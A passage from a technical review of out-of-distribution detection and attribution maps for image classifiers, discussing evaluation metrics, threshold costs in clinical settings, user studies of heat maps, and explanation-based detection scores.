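| Energy | 0.485 | 0.636 | 0.576 | 0.698 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.769 | 0.621 | 0.771 | 0.527 |

On ultrasound images, Mahalanobis distance was much better than softmax at finding annotated images but little better than chance at finding wrong diagnoses. On skin images, it was only slightly worse than softmax at finding wrong diagnoses, so the size of the trade-off depends on the task.

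A ruler in the image changes the network's features but not necessarily its diagnosis, so distance in feature space can reveal the ruler without indicating much about whether the diagnosis is right. The softmax score misses the ruler if the network stays confident. When Anthony and Kamnitsas edited the artefacts out by hand, they found cases where the artefact had made the network more confident, and some diagnoses were correct only while the artefact was there. A failure-detection score gives a detector full credit for accepting these diagnoses, even though they could become wrong if the clinic changes its rulers.

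The number of errors on familiar images matters as well. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and all of them get wrong answers. The network also gets 10% of the 9,900 ID inputs wrong, which adds 990 errors. A perfect OOD detector ranks the 100 OOD inputs below everything else. If its order among the ID inputs is unrelated to correctness, its AUROC for finding errors is

$$\frac{100 \times 1 + 990 \times 0.5}{1{,}090} \approx 0.55$$

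A detector with an AUROC of 1 for unfamiliar inputs is therefore barely better than chance at finding wrong answers.

Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both kinds of detector. They first rejected images with a poor Mahalanobis score, then rejected any others with a low softmax score. The answers for the remaining images were more accurate and fewer came from images with artefacts, but the system also rejected more images.

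For failure detection, Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). Coverage is the share of answers the system accepts, starting with the most trusted, and risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose a score ranks four answers in the order right, right, wrong, right. As coverage rises, the risk is 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which averages 0.15. If the wrong answer came last, the average would be 0.06, so a lower AURC is better. Unlike AUROC, AURC also improves when the classifier makes fewer mistakes, which helps in choosing between complete systems.

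| Target | What to compare | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | ID and OOD inputs, for each kind of shift | AUROC and FPR95 |
| Wrong prediction | Right and wrong answers, on a realistic mix of inputs | AURC, or AUROC if the classifier is fixed |
| Shifted batch | Batches with and without the shift | Share of shifted batches detected at a fixed false-alarm rate |

A per-input detector can also help reveal a change in a batch if the operator counts its alarms. If it normally flags 5% of inputs, the expected number in a batch of 1,000 is 50, with a standard deviation of about 7, so 80 alarms would be strong evidence of a change. To detect a change that leaves each image looking familiar, such as a rise in the share of melanomas, the operator would have to track the predicted diagnoses instead.

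### Setting the threshold

An operator can set a threshold without any OOD data by scoring ID images not used in training. To accept 95% of ID inputs, the operator sets the threshold at the 5th percentile of these scores. This takes a fair number of images, because with only 200 the real false-alarm rate could easily be from 2% to 8%. With 2,000, it would probably be between 4% and 6%.

The threshold doesn't determine how many of the alarms will be right, because that also depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs and catches 70% of OOD ones:

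| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| ID inputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 565 | 9,435 | 10,000 |

Only 70 of the 565 alarms are right, or about 12%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are OOD, $r$ the share of those that the detector catches and $a$ the share of ID inputs it flags, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)a}$$

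With the same detector and threshold, the share of flagged inputs that are actually OOD would be 82% if a quarter of all inputs were OOD, roughly as in the skin contest, but only 1.4% if one in a thousand were. AUROC and FPR95 would be the same in all of these cases, so an operator can't use either to work out how many false alarms to expect.

The 70% catch rate is also optimistic for near-OOD images. It corresponds to an FPR95 of 30%, but many of the near-OOD results for large networks were between 50% and 60%. At 60%, the detector would catch 40 OOD inputs and still raise 495 false alarms. Papers define FPR95 differently, which matters when comparing their results. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs.

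Whether 495 false alarms are too many depends on how harmful they are compared with missed OOD inputs. Suppose a stricter rule for raising alarms accepts 99% of ID inputs but catches only 45% of OOD ones. It produces 99 false alarms and 55 misses, compared with 495 and 30 at the original threshold. The original threshold avoids 25 misses but raises 396 more false alarms, or about 16 for each miss avoided. It is the better choice only if a miss is more than about 16 times as harmful as a false alarm. In the skin clinic, a false alarm might take two minutes of a dermatologist's time, while a missed scar might lead to an unnecessary biopsy, so the original threshold could well be better.

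The same calculation can compare any number of thresholds by choosing the one with the lowest expected cost per input:

$$C_{\text{miss}}\,\pi(1-r) + C_{\text{false}}\,(1-\pi)a$$

Here $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of accepting an OOD input and $C_{\text{false}}$ is the cost of flagging a familiar one. If some kinds of OOD input are more harmful than others, each kind needs its own frequency, catch rate and cost. For example, missing a scar that is mistaken for a carcinoma should count more than missing a ruler that leaves the diagnosis unchanged.

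The frequency of OOD inputs is usually the hardest of these numbers to find. Staff can estimate it by reviewing a random sample of all inputs, because the flagged ones alone don't show how many the detector missed. If 1% of inputs are OOD, a sample of 500 will contain only about five, so the first estimate will be rough and the clinic should keep sampling after the detector is in use.

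## What attribution maps look like on unfamiliar inputs, and what people read in them

When a detector flags an image, someone has to look at it. A clinic could show that person an attribution map alongside the image. If maps looked obviously wrong for unfamiliar images, staff might also catch some of these images that the detector missed. Whether this would work depends on how maps change when an input is unfamiliar and on what people notice in them.

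### Maps of the same clothes from four networks

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues made attribution maps for Fashion MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. They compared maps of the same pictures from a network trained on Fashion MNIST and from three networks for which the pictures were OOD. One of the three was trained to classify handwritten digits, one to tell birds from dogs, and one to classify ImageNet photographs.

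They compared each OOD network's maps with those of the clothes network, using two measures. Structural similarity measures how alike two pictures look, patch by patch. It is 1 for identical pictures, and elsewhere in the study it averaged 0.000003 between real maps and random noise. Rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by attribution and compares the two rankings. It is 1 if they match and 0 if they are unrelated.

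The table gives averages over 190 pictures for six of the 15 methods tested, with structural similarity before the slash and rank correlation after it. Guided Backpropagation is a version of input gradients that discards negative values on the way back through the network. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the picture.

| Method | Digits network | Birds-and-dogs network | ImageNet network |
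|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.57 / 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 / 0.00 | 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.67 / 0.00 |
| LIME | 0.46 / −0.01 | 0.72 / 0.18 | 0.50 / 0.01 |
| SHAP | 0.41 / 0.03 | 0.72 / 0.07 | 0.38 / −0.05 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.51 | 0.82 / 0.08 | 0.80 / 0.25 |
| VarGrad | 0.92 / 0.37 | 0.93 / 0.25 | 0.87 / 0.03 |

Most of the maps looked fairly similar, but the rankings of their pixels by attribution were mostly unrelated. Thirty-three of the 45 rank correlations (15 methods on three networks) were within 0.1 of zero. By Adebayo and colleagues' own similarity measure, the ImageNet network's maps were less similar than the birds-and-dogs network's for 14 of the 15 methods, although they single out the ImageNet network as the clearest case of visual similarity.

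Two attribution maps can look the same but have a rank correlation of zero if the pictures show only the strength of each attribution and not its sign. Suppose one map gives six pixels the values 3, −3, 2, −2, 0 and 0, and another gives them 3, 3, −2, −2, 0 and 0. The two pictures would be identical, with four bright pixels and two dark ones. But the second and third pixels each count for the class in one map and against it in the other, and the rank correlation is zero.

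The similarity scores may also be too high because the clothes are on a plain black background. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives every background pixel an attribution of zero for any network, so those parts of the maps always match. In an earlier paper, three of the same researchers used structural similarity only on ImageNet photographs, partly to avoid the artificial structure of Fashion MNIST.

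### What the comparison says about detection

In this experiment, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that two networks gave for the same picture, where one network had learned about clothes and the other had not. An operator has one network and receives different pictures, so they need to know whether the network's map for an unfamiliar picture differs from its map for a picture it was trained to recognise.

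The results show that a map can mislead. Someone who saw only the ImageNet network's map of a shirt would often see something shaped like a shirt, and might conclude that the network had recognised it. But the experiment did not test whether anyone could tell the ImageNet network's maps of clothes from its maps of ordinary photographs, so it gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. It therefore doesn't contradict *GAIA*'s observation, made on a single network and different images, that maps of OOD images look disordered.

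The near-zero rank correlations show that maps that look alike can contain very different numbers, so a numerical score computed from the maps might still flag unfamiliar inputs. But they are weak evidence that such a score would work, because the study had no control in which both networks were trained on the clothes. Two networks trained on Fashion MNIST from different random starting points might also rank the pixels in unrelated orders. An operator couldn't compute these correlations either, because they require a second network already trained on the unfamiliar class, which the operator wouldn't have.

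Maps were more useful when the fault was in a particular part of the picture. Adebayo and colleagues pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, and the network they trained on these pictures scored 97% on backgrounds with no animals in them. The maps highlighted the background. In a clinic, a map might show that a diagnosis depended on a ruler in the picture. Maps were much less useful for finding training pictures with wrong labels. A picture's maps looked much the same whether the network had learned the right or the wrong label for it, with structural similarities from 0.73 to 0.99.

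### Why a map can look sensible for any image

A map can look like a shirt even if the network has learned nothing about shirts, because some methods mostly trace the outlines in the picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, working back from the output. After each step they made new maps and compared them with the originals, since a map that depends on what the network has learned should change.

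Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same even when all the weights were random. For a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, the trained and random versions also gave almost indistinguishable maps. Such a map can't reveal an unfamiliar input, because it barely depends on the network's weights.

With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps, but the signs of the attributions changed almost immediately, and the rank correlation that includes signs fell to zero. Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, although the structural similarity between old and new Grad-CAM maps stayed about as high as for Guided Backpropagation, perhaps because soft blobs tend to look alike.

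The researchers also shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network could fit them only by memorising each one. These networks did no better than guessing on new images. Integrated Gradients maps of a handwritten zero still clearly showed the zero, and an analyst could have mistaken them for real explanations. Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected, which would be more useful as a warning.

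Some of the maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained network. To explain why, the 2018 paper analyses a very small convolutional network. It has one 3 × 3 filter with weights $w_{kl}$, followed by a ReLU at each position and a sum over all positions. The gradient of its output $\ell(x)$ at an interior pixel is

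$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. In a uniform part of the image, all the ReLUs are in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, some are on and others are off, so the gradient changes.

A single row of pixels shows the effect. Suppose the pixels have brightness 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 and 5, and the filter doubles each pixel and subtracts its two neighbours. Ignoring the ends of the row, the filter's output is −4 at the last dark pixel, 4 at the first bright one, and 0 elsewhere. If an output of 0 counts as on, the ReLU is off only at the last dark pixel. The gradient is then 1, −2 and 1 around the step in brightness and 0 everywhere else, so the map marks the edge even though the filter is untrained. The researchers suggest that something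 similar may happen in networks with many layers, but they don't prove it.

Integrated Gradients preserves the image for a different reason. It multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so even random gradients give a noisy copy of the image.

A scar also has an edge, so a map that outlines it doesn't show that the network recognised anything. Even a map that passes the sanity checks, and so depends on the network's weights, can look the same for a scar and a carcinoma, so passing them isn't enough to detect unfamiliar inputs.

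### Explanations that depend on altered inputs

Another problem with LIME and SHAP is that the altered inputs they rely on are themselves OOD. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates this with a language model trained to label single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the software replaces it with a placeholder for missing text and records how the prediction changes. The placeholder never appears in the training data for this task, so the model's output for it depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random starting weights.

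Suppose two copies of the model both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but the first gives the placeholder 0.5 and the second gives it 0.8. The importance of "superb" is then 0.45 in the first copy and 0.15 in the second, although both have learned the same thing about the word.

Earlier critics objected that one can't tell whether a drop in performance comes from the missing information or from the strangeness of the altered input. Hase and colleagues answer that for a single trained model the cause is clear, because only the input changed. Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to show what the model learned from its data, when it partly shows the effects of random starting weights and other design choices. This objection seems stronger, because it applies even when the drop is real and repeatable.

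Their solution is to make the altered inputs familiar by training on them. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label but with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random. This lowered accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, but made the models up to 22.9 points more robust to missing tokens. The method requires retraining, so a team that has only a finished model can't use it.

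The same problem affects the tests that researchers use to grade explanations. Deletion tests remove the parts that an explanation ranks highest and check how far the model's confidence falls. A related test, sufficiency, keeps only those parts. If $p$ is the model's probability for its original prediction, the score is

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(x_{\text{kept}})$$

so a lower score is supposed to mean a better explanation. Hase and colleagues calculated it for SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. For each example, they tried many random selections of tokens and kept the best. In ordinary models, these selections left confidence slightly higher than the full text did, with an average score of −1.5 percentage points. In models trained on altered text, the score was 15.4 points. Fragments unlike anything in the training data had apparently pushed the ordinary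 models close to certainty. The change in sufficiency was much smaller on the other datasets, but deletion scores fell on all of them, by up to 24 points. A good grade on either test may therefore say as much about how a model reacts to strange inputs as about the explanation.

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, address the problem for images without changing the classifier being explained. They use a method derived from ODIN to estimate how familiar each altered image is, and give unfamiliar ones less weight in the map, so the explanation contains an OOD detector. An altered image gets a weight of 1 if it is at least as similar to a known class as the original image is, and 0 if it is no more similar than a completely grey image. Between those two levels, the weight rises linearly with similarity. For example, if the similarities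 are 0.8 for the original and 0.2 for the grey image, an altered image at 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5.

This correction probably works least well when the original image is unfamiliar, because the scale treats the original as fully familiar even if it shows a scar. If the scar's similarity were only 0.25, altered images at 0.21 and 0.24 would get weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so small differences in similarity would have a large effect on the map. Input gradients and Grad-CAM avoid this problem because they use only the original image.

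### Whether maps become less stable

Some evidence suggests that attribution maps deteriorate on unfamiliar images. In *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025) studied methods that explain a prediction by choosing a small set of image regions. For familiar bird photographs, the chosen regions showed features such as the eye, beak and head markings. For species from a different collection, the regions were more fragmented and often included irrelevant background.

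Across several pairs of ID and OOD datasets, the methods' scores on insertion and deletion tests fell by up to 40%. An insertion test adds regions to a blank image in order of importance and records how quickly the class score rises. These scores depend on both the network's confidence and the choice of regions. If the network has low confidence on an unfamiliar bird, the insertion score will be low even if the regions are well chosen. The fall in scores may therefore partly duplicate information available from the network's confidence.

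Gupta and colleagues' method favours regions where the network's response is steady. It adds random noise to the network's weights several times, using more noise for inputs whose features are far from the training average. It then uses Mahalanobis distance to compare the size of the gradient at each layer with the sizes for the training data. Gupta and colleagues report that this makes explanations considerably more reliable on OOD images and improves them on familiar ones. However, a team using disorderly maps as a warning might have to avoid this method, because it is designed to make maps of unfamiliar images more orderly.

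Explanations that mark nearly the same regions can also differ in ways that a viewer can't see. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) shows a model only the parts of an image that an explanation marks as important, then reveals a few more and measures how often the prediction stays the same. In one example, LIME and SHAP marked largely overlapping regions, but the prediction was much more stable with one than with the other. The example doesn't involve unfamiliar images, but it is another reason to measure maps instead of judging them by eye.

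How much attributions change also depends on the model. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) looks for changes in the attributions of whole batches of records, using survey and income data. When a new group of people appeared in the data, attributions changed for more complex models but not for decision trees with one or two levels. A one-level tree uses a single feature, so a change in any other feature can't affect its attributions.

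### Whether people notice unfamiliar inputs

In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, most with some machine learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of four dogs at a time, with the predicted breeds and attribution maps. They rated how ready the classifier was for sale on a scale from 1 to 5 and gave a reason.

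The classifier was trained to recognize ten breeds. In the OOD condition, it worked normally but was given photographs of other breeds. Participants didn't recommend it, and the main reason they gave was that its labels were wrong. Their ratings didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of map in the study, which were input gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (an average of the gradients for several noisy copies of the image).

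The kind of map did matter when the labels were mostly right. Participants also rated a classifier that worked normally on familiar breeds, and a faulty one that had learned to recognise each breed by its background. The average ratings were:

| Classifier | Input gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

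Participants rated the normal classifier much higher than the faulty one when they saw input gradients or SmoothGrad, but slightly lower when they saw Integrated Gradients. People can evidently learn something from attribution maps, but a poor choice of map can make a normal classifier look worse than a faulty one.

The study can't show how much maps help with unfamiliar inputs, because every participant saw both labels and maps. The labels also made the OOD condition easy, since none of the ten breeds was correct and many people can tell when a dog is mislabelled. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely less on labels in a task they know nothing about, but people in that position would most need the map. For example, a dermatologist who recognises a scar can see without a map that "carcinoma" is wrong, but a less experienced colleague may not notice anything wrong with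 either the label or the map.

### Confidence, maps and similar examples

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), included the comparison missing from the dog-breed study. They showed 320 people an image, the classifier's answer and its confidence, and asked whether the answer was right. One group saw nothing else. Other groups also saw either a heat map or the three training images from the predicted class most similar to the input.

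The heat maps came from Grad-CAM, from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that most support the predicted class, or from a salient-object detector. The last of these highlights the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier at all. Two-thirds of the classifier's answers were wrong, half of them because the researchers had made tiny adversarial changes to the images. The percentages of correct judgements were:

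| Shown with the answer | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Confidence and salient object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM added almost nothing beyond the classifier's confidence score and did about as well as the salient-object map, which contains no information about the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues observed that heat maps often highlight the main object whether the answer is right or wrong. On dog breeds, none of the explanations helped, and both Extremal Perturbation and similar training images made people's judgements significantly worse.

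Heat maps did better in an analysis that left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how common they are in ImageNet. Automatically accepting answers above the best confidence threshold gave 80.8% correct decisions. People who saw only confidence reached 84.8%, and those who also saw a heat map reached up to 88.8%. This is the study's best evidence in favour of heat maps. But one of the three heat maps was the salient-object map, so the gain could come from drawing attention to the right part of the picture rather than from information about the classifier's reasoning.

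On unaltered photographs of dogs, the confidence threshold was correct 81.1% of the time. People shown confidence alone or with a heat map did worse, scoring as low as 76.5%, while people shown similar training images reached 82.9%. On adversarial photographs of dogs, heat maps and similar images tended to make people agree with wrong answers, and confidence alone worked best.

Similar training images may help because people can compare them with the input. In one example, the classifier called a bee-eater a lorikeet. The training images made the mistake visible because real lorikeets have a distinctive blue and orange pattern, while the heat map only showed where the bird was. In a small test with machine-learning researchers, the six who saw similar images judged 76.7% of answers correctly, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw Grad-CAM maps. Adebayo and colleagues also had promising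 early results with training examples. For 50 pictures with the artificial sky or bamboo backgrounds, 91% of the training images that most influenced the prediction had such backgrounds too.

These experiments concern wrong answers on classes the network knew. Staff who saw a scar next to three carcinomas would plausibly notice the difference, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't test images from unknown classes. The results for dog breeds suggest that comparison works only if people can tell the categories apart. A clinic could test this by showing staff its own images of scars and eczema, with and without each kind of explanation.

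An explanation can also make people trust a wrong answer more. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants, in which explanations made people more likely to accept a model's decisions, even wrong ones. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) also found in a user study that when the model was wrong, people tended to be more confident in it if it gave more explanation. In an experiment reported in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), uninformative explanations made participants worse at predicting what a classifier would do.

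If these effects carry over to unfamiliar inputs, a neat map of a scar could make staff more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis. For *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025), 468 people rated 1,560 explanations from three OOD datasets, but these were written explanations of a language model's answers, not attribution maps. The researchers chose only examples that the models had answered correctly, so the ratings can't show whether a poor explanation would have warned people about a wrong answer.

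## Turning explanations into detection scores

An operator can have software reduce each explanation to a number and compare it with a threshold, rather than asking staff to judge attribution maps by eye. The number might measure how unusual the map is for the predicted class, how easily the prediction changes when important features are removed, or how far the input is from another class. To show that such a score adds information beyond the model's confidence, researchers would have to compare it with strong confidence scores and then test the two together. Some made the comparison, but none of the results below comes from a combined score.

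### Comparing a map with typical maps

The most direct approach is to collect maps of training images and check whether a new map resembles them. Martinez-Seras, Del Ser and Garcia-Bringas (2022), in *Can Post-hoc Explanations Effectively Detect Out-of-Distribution Samples?*, propose a version that clusters heat maps from established attribution methods. In outline, a detector of this kind groups the training maps of each class into clusters. It then makes a map for the new input's predicted class $c$ and measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre $m_{c,k}$ of that class:

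$$s(x) = -\min_k \lVert M(x) - m_{c,k} \rVert$$

Several clusters per class are useful because a large mole and a small one may both be typical but have different maps.

The choice of distance matters. Suppose a typical map of four pixels is (0, 1, 0, 0). A familiar lesion one pixel further to the right has the map (0, 0, 1, 0), at a distance of 1.41. An unfamiliar input with attributions spread evenly over the image has the map (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), at a distance of 0.87. The detector would score the scattered map as more normal than the shifted one, which is the opposite of what the operator wants. Aligning the images or adding clusters would reduce the problem.

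An unusual map may also just reflect an unusual image, since many maps trace the outlines in the picture. A good control would be to run the same clustering on the network's features and check whether the maps detect better. Martinez-Seras and colleagues present their detector as an example of what heat maps could be used for, with limits and benefits, and they don't claim in the abstract that it outperforms confidence scores.

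### Irregular maps of adversarial images

Two related methods have more detailed results, but researchers built both to catch adversarial images.

*Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (Ko and Lim, 2021) trains a small autoencoder for each class of handwritten digit, using only input-gradient maps of ordinary digits. Each autoencoder compresses a 784-pixel map into 64 numbers and then tries to rebuild it. It should rebuild ordinary maps well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error flags the input.

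The AUROC averaged 0.958 for an attack that alters the image in one step and 0.994 for a stronger attack that takes many small steps, which is impressive for a method trained without adversarial images. Ko and Lim compared it with four other detectors of adversarial images, using figures from another publication, and one of these did better on the one-step attack at every strength. They didn't compare their score with softmax or energy. Their test images were also digits centred on a black background, which avoids the problem of shifted maps.

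Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, measured how widely the attributions within a map vary. Their attribution for each pixel value is the fall in the predicted class's probability when that value becomes zero:

$$\phi_i(x) = p_c(x) - p_c(x_{(i)})$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ is the image with value $i$ set to zero. A small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so computing its map takes 3,072 extra passes through the network. The score is the interquartile range of the attributions, the difference between their 75th and 25th percentiles. It was usually larger for adversarial images than for ordinary ones.

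This score depends heavily on the model's confidence. With two classes, if hiding a pixel value changes the gap between the logits by a small amount $\delta$, the top probability $p$ changes by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$. For a $\delta$ of 0.1, the change is about 0.024 when $p$ is 0.6 but only 0.0001 when $p$ is 0.999. A confident prediction therefore tends to have a narrow range of attributions whatever the image shows.

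This would help explain why Yang and colleagues found that the simple score did badly on adversarial images designed to get high confidence. They therefore also measured the range of attributions for units in the network's middle layers, and combined these measurements using a logistic regression trained on 1,000 adversarial images and their 1,000 originals. On other images from digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets, the method matched or beat three earlier detectors, including Mahalanobis distance. The comparison did not include softmax or energy scores.

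Good results on adversarial images may not carry over to natural OOD inputs. An attacker's change often leaves the image close to a decision boundary, where hiding a few pixels can easily change the model's answer, so the attributions are irregular. A photograph of a scar hasn't been altered in this way and has no similar reason to be near a boundary. The regression in the multi-layer version also learned to recognise the effects of attacks, which are absent from the photograph.

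A detector that works on natural OOD inputs may still fail on adversarial ones. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) notes that OOD detectors have difficulty recognising adversarial images as outliers.

### Checking whether the prediction holds

An explanation can also guide a test of the prediction. Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, use attributions to choose which features to remove, then count how often the label stays the same. Their method needs only the trained network, so a team can use it without access to the training data.

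Let $A_j$ be the attribution of feature $j$ and $x_j$ its value, with a baseline of zero. The software creates altered copies of the input by setting features to zero, choosing feature $j$ with probability

$$P_j = \frac{|A_j / x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k / x_k|}$$

The score is the share of copies that keep the original label. If 90 of 100 copies do, it is 0.9.

With Integrated Gradients, dividing a feature's attribution by its value gives the feature's average gradient, which shows how strongly the output responds to the feature. Suppose three features have values of 2, 1 and 4 and attributions of 4, 1 and −2. The ratios are 2, 1 and −0.5, so the probabilities of choosing the features, based on the ratios' absolute values, are 57%, 29% and 14%. The third feature has a larger absolute attribution than the second, but the output responds less to each unit of it. Choosing features this way is much more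 efficient than choosing at random, because most pixels in a large image barely affect the label.

The paper's main illustration is a photograph of a sailing boat with an adversarial patch that causes the network to classify it as a banana. Masking the 4% of the image with the highest attributions often changed the label back to the boat, while the photograph without the patch kept its label under the same masking. The test works well here because the wrong label depends on a small area. Jha and colleagues say that wrong labels on OOD inputs often depend on a small set of features too, but masking 4% of a scar that is pink all over would leave the rest pink, so the label might not change.

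For a network trained on digits, 70% of digit images scored above 0.85, compared with 19% of the clothes in Fashion MNIST and 26% of the letters in notMNIST. The scores clearly differ, but a threshold of 0.85 would flag 30% of familiar images, six times the false-alarm rate that FPR95 allows. These figures also leave the AUROC very uncertain. If a threshold accepts a share $t$ of ID inputs and $f$ of OOD inputs, then

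$$t(1-f) \;\le\; \text{AUROC} \;\le\; 1 - f(1-t)$$

For the clothes, this gives anything from 0.57 to 0.94.

Jha and colleagues compared their score with a calibrated confidence model, which uses held-out data to convert logits into better probabilities. They compared the two only on rotated digits, not on clothes or letters. Rotation lowered both the score and the network's accuracy, so the score may be useful for detecting wrong answers. But inputs near a decision boundary have both low confidence and labels that change easily, so the two scores could flag many of the same images. As with LIME and SHAP, the altered copies are also unfamiliar to the network, which is another reason a label may change.

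### Measuring the distance to another class

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would alter the model's answer. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, use the size of that change as a detection score. They expect unfamiliar inputs to lie closer to decision boundaries and so need smaller changes.

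They measure the change in the network's final features, which takes less computation than searching over pixels. For an input with features $\phi(x)$, predicted class $c$ and $K$ possible classes, the score is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{y \ne c}\frac{\lVert z_y - \phi(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert \phi(x) - \mu\rVert_2}$$

where $z_y$ is the counterfactual for class $y$ and $\mu$ is the average of the training features. Suppose there are three classes and two inputs, each at a distance of 5 from the training average. If the counterfactuals for one input are at distances of 3 and 5, it scores 0.8. If those for the other are at 1 and 1.5, it scores 0.25 and looks less familiar.

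The simpler way to find $z_y$ is to take the nearest training image that the network assigns to class $y$. A method called NICE goes further and replaces the input's features with those of the training image, looking for a closer point where the answer changes. Stoica and colleagues used NICE for the CIFAR-10 result in this table of average AUROCs, and nearest training images for the other two:

| Familiar data | Softmax | Energy | Nearest neighbours | fDBD | Counterfactual distance |
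|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.907 | 0.910 | 0.931 | 0.932 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.793 | 0.815 | 0.829 | 0.820 | 0.971 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.870 | 0.881 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 0.926 |

The detector fDBD uses a fast approximation of the distance to decision boundaries. For nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10, the table gives the average of the four results. The paper misprints that average as 0.892.

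On CIFAR-10, counterfactual distance had only a tiny advantage over the best baselines. ViM, which combines features and logits, reached an AUROC of 0.934, and fDBD had a better FPR95 (23.8% against 25.8%). On photographs of places, counterfactual distance did worse than plain softmax, with an AUROC of 0.868 against 0.889.

Counterfactual distance's advantage on CIFAR-100 is so large that it needs independent replication. Every baseline in the table did worse there than on CIFAR-10, while counterfactual distance improved. Stoica and colleagues suggest that more classes help because the score can use more boundaries. But when they measured distances to only 25 classes instead of all the others, the AUROC was still 0.969, so the number of boundaries doesn't seem to explain much.

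On ImageNet-200, most of the improvement came from OpenImage-O, one of the four OOD sets, where FPR95 was 1.6%, compared with 27.2% for fDBD. On the other three, FPR95 averaged 44.2%, worse than fDBD's 37.6%. On SSB-hard, the near-OOD set among those three, AUROC was practically the same as for softmax (0.806 against 0.803) and FPR95 was worse (73.6% against 66.1%).

Even a large advantage would not show that explanations contain a separate signal, because distance to a boundary is closely related to confidence. The network's last layer is linear. If $w_c$ is the weight vector for class $c$, the features have to move at least this far before class $y$ overtakes class $c$:

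$$\frac{S_c(x) - S_y(x)}{\lVert w_c - w_y \rVert_2}$$

If the gap between the logits is 6 and the difference between the weight vectors has length 3, this distance is 6/3 = 2. The numerator is the gap that softmax already uses. Replacing the exact boundary with the nearest training image adds information about where the training data lie, but a nearest-neighbour detector also uses such information. The score doesn't use an attribution map.

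The method does give staff images to compare with the input, because it has already found the nearest training images from the other classes. Stoica and colleagues trained a network on the digits 0 to 5 and showed it an 8, which it classified as a 3. The nearest 3s looked different from the 8, whose features were closer to those of some 2s. Such comparisons might help staff, as similar training images did in Nguyen and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, but Stoica and colleagues haven't tested them on users.

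### Detectors that come with an explanation

Some detectors produce a picture along with the score, which makes it easy to assume that an explanation did the detecting.

In *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hornauer and Belagiannis train a decoder network to draw heat maps from a classifier's features and predicted class. The decoder learns to draw a blank map for familiar images. For each unfamiliar training image, the software finds the familiar image of the predicted class whose features are closest, and the decoder learns to draw the difference between the two images. At test time, the score is the average strength of the map.

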